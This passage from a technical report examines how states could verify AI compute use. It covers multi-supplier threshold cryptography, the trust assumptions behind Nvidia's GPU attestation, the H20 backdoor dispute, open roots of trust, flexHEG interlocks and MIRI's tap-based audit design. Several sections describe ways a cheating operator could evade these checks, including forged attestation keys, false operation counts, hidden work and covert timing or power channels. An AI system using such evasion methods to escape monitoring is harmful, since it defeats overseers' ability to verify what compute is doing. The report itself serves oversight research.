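2. Each chip sends the others a fingerprint of Yᵢ, and reveals Yᵢ itself only after all the fingerprints have arrived. Without this step, a malicious chip could wait for the other values and choose its own to steer the result.
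3. The chips add the values to get the public key, Y = Y₁ + … + Yₖ. The matching private key is x₁ + … + xₖ, which no chip ever computes.

To decrypt a message, each chip applies its share of the private key to the encrypted data, and combining the results reveals the message. Recovering the key requires all k shares, so the key is safe even if k − 1 of the chips are malicious and work together. It is also safe if every chip is malicious, as long as they serve different adversaries who don't cooperate.

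Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips, which they divided into 40 groups of three. The design tolerates up to two malicious chips in each group, or 80 of the 120 in total. The board reached 315 decryptions and 77 signatures a second. Decryption took less than 1% longer with a group than with a single chip, because the chips work at the same time. Creating a key took about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one.

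These speeds are enough for many uses of cryptographic keys, but they are little evidence of how well the approach would handle AI workloads. Myst also relies on trusted people to write the chips' software and choose the suppliers.

The design has a tradeoff between confidentiality and availability. If decryption needs all three chips, any one of them can block it by not taking part. Mavroudis and colleagues also describe groups of t chips in which any k can decrypt. With five chips and a threshold of three, the system keeps working if two chips don't take part, but stealing the key takes only three malicious chips instead of five.

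Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the security of a group with a simple formula. If each chip is compromised with probability p, and the chips are independent of one another, the probability that at least one is honest is

1 − pᵏ

The cost grows in proportion to k, while the chance of failure, pᵏ, shrinks exponentially. But this is true only if the chips are independent. Suppose that, with probability q, a shared fault compromises all the chips at once, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance of failure is then

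q + (1 − q)pᵏ

The table shows both formulas for p = 10% and q = 1%.

| Chips in the group | Chance that all are compromised, if independent | Chance with a 1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% |

With ten chips, the simple formula understates the risk by a factor of 100 million. Adding chips cannot bring the risk below q, so after the third chip, the buyer would gain more from looking for shared faults than from adding suppliers.

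Chips from two suppliers can share a fault if the suppliers license the same block from a third company, use the same design software or load the same cryptographic library. The suppliers may also collude or answer to the same government. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that if all the chips have one designer, Myst protects only against attacks during manufacture. Using 120 copies of the same chip then gives no more protection against the designer than using one.

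A shared fault can be accidental. Mavroudis and colleagues cite researchers who used faults in the random number generators of Taiwanese identity cards to break 184 keys. If every chip in a group had the same faulty generator, an attacker might be able to guess all the shares.

Secret sharing could also hide some data from AI accelerators. To multiply a secret matrix A by a matrix B modulo a prime, the owner picks a random matrix A₁ and sets A₂ = A − A₁. One supplier's accelerator computes A₁B, another's computes A₂B, and the sum of the results is AB. Each accelerator receives only random numbers in place of A, but both receive B. If A holds a user's data and B holds the model's weights, this protects the data but not the weights. It also doubles the arithmetic. The steps between multiplications are harder to split, so either the accelerators have to exchange many messages or a trusted device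 has to do those steps.

Finding independent suppliers is also harder for accelerators than for smart cards. Mavroudis and colleagues named five smart-card manufacturers with their own foundries. Leading AI accelerators come from a few designers who mostly use the same foundry, so a compromise there could affect both halves of a split computation.

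## What attestation by Nvidia's GPUs proves to a buyer

Few buyers of leading AI accelerators can choose among independent suppliers, and outsiders can't read the full designs. Nvidia instead offers customers remote attestation, in which a GPU signs a statement about the firmware it is running. Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of features for keeping data secret from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia added these features with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100.

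*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of how the system works on the H100. The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed it by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents. They had to work this way because Nvidia has published only overviews and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed.

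### From the fused key to the signed report

To provide confidential computing, a GPU needs an Intel or AMD processor that runs a confidential virtual machine, a software environment in encrypted memory that the operator can't read. A program inside the virtual machine, called the verifier, checks the GPU in six steps, and the customer relies on Nvidia's claims at each step.

1. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key in tiny fuses that nobody can later rewrite. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU. The customer has to believe that nobody kept a copy of the secret key.
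2. When the GPU starts, its internal controllers start one after another, and each piece of firmware needs a valid signature from Nvidia before it can run. The customer has to believe that Nvidia signs only harmless firmware and that the controllers really check the signatures.
3. The GPU measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It combines the fused secret with some of these measurements to produce an attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key. The customer has to believe that the GPU measures the same firmware that it runs.
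4. The verifier sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The GPU returns a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one component or setting, and signs it with the attestation key. The customer has to believe that the reporting circuit fills in the records truthfully.
5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the GPU's identity to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so a tampered driver can't substitute another. It also asks a service described in Nvidia's *API Documentation* whether the GPU's certificate is still valid. The customer has to believe Nvidia's answer.
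6. The verifier downloads files of reference values, which Nvidia has also signed, and compares them with the hashes in the report. If everything matches, the customer can put the GPU to work. The customer has to believe that the reference firmware is harmless.

The buyer still depends on Nvidia if the comparison is run elsewhere. Intel's attestation service can check a GPU's report without forwarding it to Nvidia, but it gets the reference values and the certificate status from Nvidia.

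Customers of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs go through a similar process. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that combines the GPU's report with a signed statement from an Intel processor, so customers have to trust Intel as well as Nvidia. The links between GPUs are also encrypted.

### What the signature establishes

If all the checks succeed, the customer knows that somebody with the private attestation key signed this list of hashes after receiving the random number. The customer needs further assumptions to conclude anything more.

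| What the customer wants to conclude | What must also be true | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine GPU signed the report | No copy of the key exists outside the chip | Nvidia and its manufacturing partners |
| The GPU is running the firmware in the report | The circuits that measure and report are honest | Nvidia |
| The firmware is harmless | The reference firmware has no hidden functions | Nvidia |
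| The whole chip is harmless | The circuits have no hidden functions either | Nobody, because the report covers only firmware and settings |

Anyone with a copy of the key could sign whatever hashes the verifier expects, without owning a GPU. Gu and colleagues find that only one security processor on the GPU can read the fused key, but this doesn't rule out copies made before the key reached the chip. For its network switches, Nvidia describes a certifying entity at each manufacturing facility. If it does the same for GPUs, an insider at any of these facilities might be able to certify a false identity.

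Nvidia's terms for confidential computing also allow it to collect information about a customer's GPU, including its "device unique identity key pair". Strictly speaking, a key pair includes the private key. The wording is probably imprecise, since collecting private keys would defeat the purpose of attestation, but a buyer can't confirm that.

Checking that the reporting circuit reports the true values is just as hard. If the GPU ran altered firmware but reported the hash of the approved version, the signature would be valid and every value would match the expected one. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which circuit writes the report. A talk by Nvidia attributed the task to one security processor, and Nvidia's patents attribute it to another. Gu and colleagues point out that it makes no difference which one does it if both are trusted, but a buyer who trusts neither doesn't know which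 to inspect first.

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of the GPU's control interface the operator can still read in confidential mode. They read all 4.2 million positions, and 99.78% returned zero. This protects well against a curious operator but makes inspection harder, because a zero can mean that a position is empty or that the GPU is hiding its value. Another 1,042 positions returned other values. Nvidia hasn't documented most of them, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain what they are for.

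The reference values have a similar problem. A hash identifies a piece of firmware but doesn't describe what it does. Even what Nvidia has hashed can be unclear to outsiders, as a developer's question on its forum shows: *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

A buyer can reduce its dependence on Nvidia's reference values by recording the hashes of the firmware it first receives and rejecting any change. This protects against a malicious update, but not against a backdoor in the first version. The buyer would also have to go without security fixes or approve each one. Nvidia could also publish the firmware's source code and exact build instructions. Anyone could then compile the code, confirm that the resulting firmware matches the reference hash, and search the code for hidden functions.

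Attestation would not expose the leak in the multiply-accumulate unit, because that leak is in the circuit. The GPU could run firmware with no malicious code, produce an accurate report and still send data to the debug port.

Attestation is much more useful to a customer who trusts Nvidia but not the cloud company that runs the machines. It can expose unapproved firmware and some fake GPUs, and Gu and colleagues note that it requires no changes to applications. But it doesn't show where a GPU is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

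### Attacks outside the guarantee

According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's system has to withstand an operator who controls the host's software, intercepts traffic between the processor and GPU, or removes the GPU from the machine. It doesn't have to withstand an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the connections or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The system also doesn't guarantee availability, since an operator can always switch the machine off.

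Since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have defeated some of the protections that confidential computing relies on. Intel and AMD have replied that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. That is reasonable for companies selling to well-guarded data centres, but it leaves a serious gap for a Verifier checking a rival state, because the rival owns the building and can take as long as it likes to attack the hardware.

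Even within these limits, the protection has gaps. Gu and colleagues traced six routes by which data travels between the processor and the GPU. The system encrypted most of the data and commands, but the operator could still see some accompanying information, such as the status of commands, and might be able to interfere with the order of commands. The researchers couldn't judge the route used by CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because its software is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia before publication.

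### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a less powerful GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government restricted its sale in April 2025, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents.

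TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's two grounds. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It didn't name the experts, and it doesn't appear to have published a test of an H20, a circuit or a piece of firmware to support the claim.

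The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require makers of advanced chips to include ways of verifying the chips' location. *China Investigates NVIDIA's H20 Chips for Surveillance Risks* (Ticong, 2025) describes further requirements to detect tampering and unauthorised use. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supported such measures, said that many existing chips, including Nvidia's, already had the technology to verify location, according to *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* on the Vietnamese site dientuungdung.vn. Foster was describing what the chips could do with suitable software, which is a weaker claim than saying they contain a hidden tracker.

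Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, a spokesperson said the company's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In August, Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. These are good arguments against building a backdoor, and they give Nvidia a commercial reason not to build one. But the post contains no technical evidence about the H20 and doesn't name the chip.

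A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had nevertheless begun discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

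In January 2026, the United States set rules for selling the more powerful H200 to China. Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales* reports that an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. That test shows whether a chip meets the export limits but doesn't show whether it has a backdoor. The chips must also pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which gives a suspicious buyer one more place to worry about tampering.

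By December 2026, American chipmakers had approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips, including the H200 and a chip from AMD, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Chinese companies were also moving to domestic chips. For example, Alibaba was training its next main AI model on its own chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. This shift has several causes, including the export controls, so it isn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

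### Evidence that could have settled it

The dispute was partly about what "tracking" meant. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that would let owners monitor their GPUs, and again denied that the chips contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. According to Nvidia's announcement, the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, relies on the same attestation service and reference files as confidential computing. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* explains that the tool lets the US Commerce Department audit which chips a provider has and where they are.

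Nvidia's denial and the American claims about tracking could both be true, because existing GPUs can help to verify their own location without a hidden tracker if the owner installs the right software. However, the owner has less choice about installing it once Nvidia makes it a condition of supply.

"Remote shutdown" is also ambiguous. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists "revoked" as a possible status for a GPU's certificate. A GPU with a revoked certificate could presumably still calculate, but customers who insist on a valid attestation would stop using it. Nvidia could also sign firmware that disables a chip, but somebody would have to install it. A buyer who fears the American government might reasonably want protection against both, although neither is a hidden kill switch.

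The regulator had access to H20s in China. If its experts had made one reveal its location or shut down without the owner's cooperation, they could have settled the matter in the regulator's favour by publishing the method and letting an independent laboratory repeat it. The lack of such a demonstration is evidence against the allegation, but it is weak because the regulator might have kept a discovery secret, and a well-designed shutdown command would be almost impossible to find by testing.

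Nvidia had the harder task of proving that something doesn't exist. An attestation from an H20 would have been useless, since it would have relied on Nvidia's own keys and reference values. Strong evidence would have had to include:

- the HDL source and firmware source for the whole chip;
- a comparison of that source with H20s that the regulator picked at random;
- a proof that no outside message can stop the chip or make it reveal its location, apart from a published list of exceptions;
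- a way for the owner to block firmware updates.

Nobody has publicly done the second or third of these for a chip this size, and the first would have meant giving Nvidia's most valuable secrets to a foreign government. Nvidia therefore had almost no chance of winning the dispute on technical grounds, whether or not the allegation was true.

A cheaper test would have been to run some H20s in a sealed network and record all their traffic. This could reveal a chip that reports its location without being asked, but not one that waits for a command. For some buyers, permanent isolation would be more useful than any test, because a remote command can't easily reach machines with no outside connection. A company that sells AI services over the internet can't isolate its machines so completely.

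### Open-source roots of trust

Nvidia's customers have to rely on a root of trust whose design they can't read. Two projects publish designs for alternatives. Google and several partners announced OpenTitan in 2019, and the British non-profit company lowRISC manages it. Its main design is a small security chip that sits beside a larger one. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. It is a block that goes inside data-centre processors and GPUs, where it measures the first firmware to run and signs the attestation.

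Both projects publish their HDL source, firmware, documentation and tests, so anyone can search them for hidden functions. Caliptra can require both the vendor's and the owner's signatures on its firmware, which lets the owner veto updates. The owner can also add random data to the fuses after delivery and use an identity derived from that data, so a copy of the factory secret is no longer enough to imitate the chip.

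Engineers have tested OpenTitan and Caliptra extensively in simulation and have used formal proofs on some parts, such as OpenTitan's processor core and several of Caliptra's cryptographic circuits. The security company NCC Group also reviewed an early version of Caliptra for Microsoft in 2023. This is far more scrutiny than outsiders can give Nvidia's closed firmware, but it doesn't prove that either design is free of hidden functions. Manufacturers also add parts that aren't public, such as the foundry's standard cells, memory blocks and analogue circuits.

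The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes an OpenTitan chip that Google chose for its Chromebooks, and AMD has announced plans to use Caliptra. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but neither design appears in the H100's startup sequence as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, so H100 buyers don't benefit from either project being open.

An open block in a chip proves little unless it controls the rest of the chip. It could be the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about. For example, a chip could contain a perfect copy of Caliptra while another controller starts the chip with different firmware.

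An attestation can be false even if the vendor hasn't installed a decoy. Caliptra measures its own firmware, but it can also accept measurements of later firmware from other parts of the chip, in which case it signs a hash it didn't compute. If the other part supplies a false hash, the attestation will be false even though Caliptra works exactly as published.

Write K for the open block, R for the rest of the chip and A for what the block assumes about its surroundings, for example that nothing else can read its key and that every measurement it receives is true. To show that the attestation is truthful, a Verifier has to establish two claims:

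- K gives truthful attestations whenever A holds.
- R always satisfies A.

Anyone can work on the first claim, because K is public. The second depends on the vendor's private design, or at least on every circuit that can reach the block's key, supply its measurements or start a processor without the block. A designer can keep this set of circuits small by giving the block few connections and preventing the rest of the chip from starting until the block releases it. If the vendor disclosed those circuits, a proof about them would be much more realistic than a proof about a whole GPU.

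Such a proof would make the attestation believable, but the attestation would still cover only firmware. To stop the arithmetic circuits from leaking data, the open block would also have to control every route data can take off the chip, and no current accelerator is known to give it that control.

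## Moving the check to a separate device beside the accelerator

Engineers could seal an accelerator in a box with one exit and put a small trusted device in that exit. This would let them control, from outside the chip, every route by which data leaves the accelerator.

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must be correct and uncompromised for a guarantee to hold. For a buyer who relies on attestation, it includes the whole accelerator. W(X) denotes a wrapper W with a chip X inside it. If the wrapper works, the Verifier needs W(X) ⊨ P for every chip X, including the worst one a rival could put in the box, instead of D ⊨ P for the accelerator's design. Someone still has to search the wrapper for hidden functions, but it is far smaller than the accelerator. This approach suits rules about what enters and leaves the box better than rules about what happens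 inside.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, and the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview that opens the study, describes a design that adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an accelerator. The guarantee processor, ideally a small general-purpose chip with a published design, monitors the accelerator's work and signs statements about it. The enclosure surrounds both chips and the memory, and wipes their secret keys if anyone breaks in.

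Dalrymple imagined chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and never report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues consider this probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody could justifiably trust an untried enclosure without occasional inspections. Their broader version can enforce rules, or just produce statements that the owner chooses to share.

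The second part of the study, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compares four places for the check.

| Where the check runs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits designed into the accelerator | Hardest to bypass | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| A component added later, such as a new network card | Fits existing accelerators | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
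| New firmware | Quick to install | Usually needs the chip designer's signature, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Software on the host processor | Quickest to install | Can record work but can't stop the owner from running something else |

The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responding. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that somebody has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and the aim is to verify past work. A tamper-responding enclosure acts as soon as it detects tampering. Its walls might contain a fine mesh of conducting wire, so that a hole changes the mesh's electrical resistance. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation or sudden temperature changes, with a battery to keep them running when the power is off.

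An enclosure meant to protect secrets responds to tampering by erasing the keys and the data. One meant to hold a state to its future promises also has to destroy the accelerator before anyone can separate it from the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with a voltage surge from charged capacitors, or with thousands of tiny one-way switches built into the chip. They also mention a thin layer of material that burns very hot, which they call more experimental.

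### Putting the processor on the data path

A guarantee processor that only reads the accelerator's memory has the same problem as attestation, because an untrustworthy accelerator might return false contents. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a guarantee processor placed on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The interlock can work without access to the accelerator's internals, and it encrypts the accelerator's output so that only approved devices can read it.

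An interlock has to keep up with the link it guards. Petrie and Aarne give these rough figures for an H100.

| Link | Data rate (gigabytes a second) | Work to encrypt it all, as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| To the accelerator's own memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| To nearby accelerators (NVLink) | 900 | 3% |
| To the rest of the machine and the wider network (PCIe) | 128 | 0.5% |

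Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Current models handle up to 100 gigabytes a second and often contain their own encryption circuits and processors. Data-centre operators can swap the card for another maker's, as Amazon already does. However, traffic between GPUs over NVLink doesn't pass through the card. One of Nvidia's current racks joins 72 GPUs this way, so an interlock in the network card would treat the rack as one very large accelerator, and the enclosure would have to surround the whole rack.

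This arrangement could keep the leaking multiply-accumulate unit's data from getting out, even if nobody found the leak. The unit would still copy its data to the debug port, but the port would lead only into the sealed box. But a cleverer designer could hide the data in something the interlock has to let through, such as the last digits of an answer or the timing of messages. The interlock also can't detect a shutdown command hidden in ordinary input.

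### From a running count to a signed statement

Suppose a state has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, and wants to prove that a new model is within the limit. Petrie and Aarne sketch how interlocks could produce the evidence:

1. The operators switch off every accelerator for long enough to clear its memory, so that none starts with results from earlier work. Each interlock then picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
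2. While the accelerator works, its interlock keeps count of the operations.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock attaches its log. The log has one entry for each accelerator whose work could have influenced the data.
4. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. Where it already has an entry for an accelerator, it keeps the higher count.
5. If data comes from outside the cluster, the interlock records its size and hash.
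6. When the finished model leaves, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log. The guarantee processors can then add up the entries and sign a shorter statement, that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number.

The separate entries prevent double counting. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second, which does 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would reach 5,000. The log gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators is only about 30 megabytes.

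The fifth step is meant to stop a cheater from passing off the results of another training run as training data. An auditor might confirm that people wrote the data, or merely that it already existed some months earlier. If the data had to be at least three months old, a cheater who chained together ten runs of 10^26 operations would need more than two years.

The second step is much less reliable. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can count the operations, and suggest using the accelerator's performance counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use. But an untrustworthy accelerator could report false counts and might not carry out the instructions it receives. The Verifier could instead assume that the chip ran at full speed the whole time, but a distrusted designer can publish false performance figures, as Baker and colleagues warned. So with the interlock, the Verifier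 no longer has to trust the accelerator about where data went, but still has to trust it to some extent about how much work it did.

For the long term, Petrie and Aarne prefer to have the developer declare each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor recompute a random part of the results. This could expose a false declaration, but undeclared work would have to be detected another way, such as through higher power use.

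### How small and simple the trusted chip can be

Like Walfish's checking chip, the guarantee processor would be easier to inspect if it were made on an old production line. But Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell GPU, which is made on a 4 nm process. At 40 nm, where the German inspectors still found every altered cell, Walfish's rule of thumb implies 100 times the area and 1,000 times the energy for the same work. The guarantee processor would then be half the size of the Blackwell chip and use about five times as much power.

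Node names exaggerate the real difference in size, so these figures are pessimistic. Petrie and Aarne also say that less computing power could work. With 1% of the accelerator's power, a 40 nm chip could recheck about one operation in 100,000, which would still catch an accelerator that falsifies its results on a large scale. A slow, inspectable chip can therefore check the accelerator if it only samples operations, but the encryption at full link speed needs separate, faster circuits.

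Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to gain confidence in the processor. Its makers could publish the design and let inspectors scan random samples. They could also use an FPGA, a chip whose logic its owner sets after manufacture. An FPGA has a regular structure that is easier to check, and the owner can arrange the same logic in different ways, so someone who tampers with the blank chip can't predict where a particular circuit will be. A third option is to use three processors from different makers and take a majority vote of their outputs, but Petrie and Aarne note that using three gives a saboteur more chances to interfere with the accelerator.

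*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also build nested enclosures. If one set of protections added 5% to the cost of an accelerator, two might add 10%, which Aarne and Petrie don't think would make the approach unworkable.

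They consider the processor's logic easier to trust than the enclosure, because people can verify logic after the fact but have no comparable way to prove that a box is tamper-proof. They therefore favour designing the enclosure jointly and stating a reason for every choice. Publishing a finished design may not be enough, as people have long speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards.

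The guarantee processor also needs updates, and whoever can approve them can change what it checks. Petrie and Aarne propose that it accept an update only if a set number of the parties have signed it, so the trusted computing base includes enough of those parties to outvote a dishonest one.

### Time, cost and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million.

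| Project | Estimated work (person-years) |
|---|---|
| Adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres | 2 to 10 |
| Studying existing processors and designing an open guarantee processor | 12 to 44 |
| Recording and checking the operations that accelerators perform | About 24 |
| Checking those records against agreed rules | 14 or more |

Together these come to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, which is small compared with the cost of designing a leading accelerator. The wait is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. In April 2025 they estimated that a retrofitted or firmware version could be in use within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. If manufacturers had to design it into their accelerators, the estimate was 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older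 ones in leading AI development.

One existing prototype takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use. These measurements could help cross-check other evidence, but the device observes the accelerator from outside and doesn't control its data.

### Doing without chips that both sides trust

The second proposal is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya's draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, advises researchers to give very low priority to building processors that two rival states can both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried to do this for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities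 in an electronic system".

Cankaya's rule is that a state should never trust a chip it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. So each side brings its own chips, both sides' chips receive the same data, and nothing leaves until their results agree. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones without digital logic. The most important is the optical splitter, which copies the light in one glass fibre into two. Its simplest form is two fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

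The Verifier's main instrument is the network tap, a device that receives a copy of the traffic on a link. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps. Cankaya's version would be an FPGA that runs no software and does almost nothing except hash the traffic. It needs no change to the accelerators. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

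### One request, from the server to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot on the Prover's servers. The first four steps happen for all traffic, all the time:

1. The question enters a group of servers over a fibre, and the reply leaves the same way. A splitter copies the light to the Verifier's tap.
2. The tap computes a hash for each batch of traffic. It doesn't know where the question starts or ends.
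3. The hashes leave the building through a relay that the Prover controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times of its own choosing, so the tap can't hide a message in the flicker or the timing. Splitters let the Prover check that the tap sent only correct hashes, and let the Verifier's device check that the relay didn't change them.
4. The Prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each batch contains.

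The audit can happen much later, and covers only a random sample:

5. The Verifier picks some hashes and sends them over a one-way link to the auditing environment. This is a small, isolated group of computers inside the Prover's own data centre.
6. The Prover supplies the matching traffic. The auditing environment contains at least three independent sets of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each set confirms the hashes and pieces the question and reply together.
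7. Each set runs the model again and checks that it gives the same reply. It then applies the agreed rules, for example that the model is on an approved list and that nobody used it for a banned purpose.
8. The sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through another relay. If there is no violation, it might consist only of the hashes that the Verifier picked.

The Prover fails the audit if it can't supply traffic that matches a hash. A different reply in step 7 could mean a false claim or a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation, as does any disagreement among the computers.

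Step 7 is affected by the rounding problem that makes two honest runs of a model differ. Cankaya proposes that the Prover record everything that affects rounding, such as the chip type, the software versions and how the work was divided. During normal use, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the Prover has just one number to keep logging. Cankaya has shown with a 4-billion-parameter model that software can then reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, without the same hardware. But the program isn't yet efficient, and leading models are hundreds of times larger.

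The system as a whole is still at the design stage. For instance, Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built an important part of the tap, the filter that removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic, in fixed FPGA logic.

### What the Verifier still has to trust

Both proposals shorten the list of things a Verifier must trust inside the accelerator, and add things outside it.

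| | Attestation alone | flexHEG with an interlock | Cankaya's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator | All its circuits and firmware | Its count of operations, unless another measurement confirms it | Its stated capacity, when looking for hidden work |
| Keys and reference values | The vendor's | The guarantee processor's keys, and enough of the parties that approve updates | The Verifier's own |
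| Checking devices | The vendor's reporting circuits | The guarantee processor, its encryption circuits and any network switch that computes on the data | The Verifier's own taps and auditing computers |
| Physical protection | The chip's package | The enclosure | The splitters, cables, sensors and guards |

Cankaya's list contains no digital device made by a rival, which is an advantage over flexHEG. But each side must be able to make its own chips. An older domestic foundry could make simple taps, so more countries could do this than the few with leading-edge foundries. Countries with no foundry would have to rely on an ally.

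The wrapper in Cankaya's architecture is also much larger. It is a guarded part of a data centre, whereas flexHEG's could be a box around a single accelerator.

### Work that never crosses the link

A tap captures network traffic but not the arithmetic done on the chips, so the Prover could run secret work inside the monitored group and send nothing out. For ordinary use of AI models, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred accelerators, with taps only on the slower links to the outside. A group of 300 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations. The Prover therefore couldn't hide a very large training run in a group that size, but could secretly adapt or run an existing model.

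Secret work is only useful if someone can get the results out. Besides the monitored link, a cheater might use radio signals or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya thinks the Verifier could hold such channels below a few kilobits a second with filters and deliberate noise. At one kilobit a second, copying out a model with 32 billion 8-bit parameters would take about eight years, so the limit would stop someone from stealing the model. But a hidden user could still ask the model questions, because the same channel carries about 125 characters of text a second, which is faster than anyone can read.

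Cankaya would look for hidden work by comparing the machines' capacity with the work that the Prover has declared. The Verifier could also fill all the memory with random numbers and demand some of them back within a short deadline, which would leave no room for a hidden model. For a group of servers, this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives, so it would interrupt normal use. Both checks depend on knowing the hardware's true memory and speed. If the designer gave the accelerator more of either than it disclosed, the hidden work could fit in the difference.

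Training is harder to monitor because the accelerators exchange enormous amounts of data. According to Cankaya, verifiers could either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, which leaves more room for secret work, or tap the fastest links, probably by sampling the light at random. Engineers are still testing whether such sampling works at current speeds. For an interlock that can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest authenticating a secret random selection of messages, so that a cheater couldn't tell which ones were safe to alter. This requires less processing but no longer keeps the data secret.

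### Whether an enclosure can withstand a state

In 2025, only four security devices on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older device from one of the same manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find it hard to estimate what each break-in would cost.

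AI accelerators are also harder to enclose than these devices. An enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving openings for tools. Technicians need to make repairs, too. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,000 H100s, in which faulty hardware caused many of the 466 interruptions. The owner needs spare accelerators inside the enclosure if it has to stay shut permanently, but if technicians can open it, a cheater can pass off tampering as a repair.

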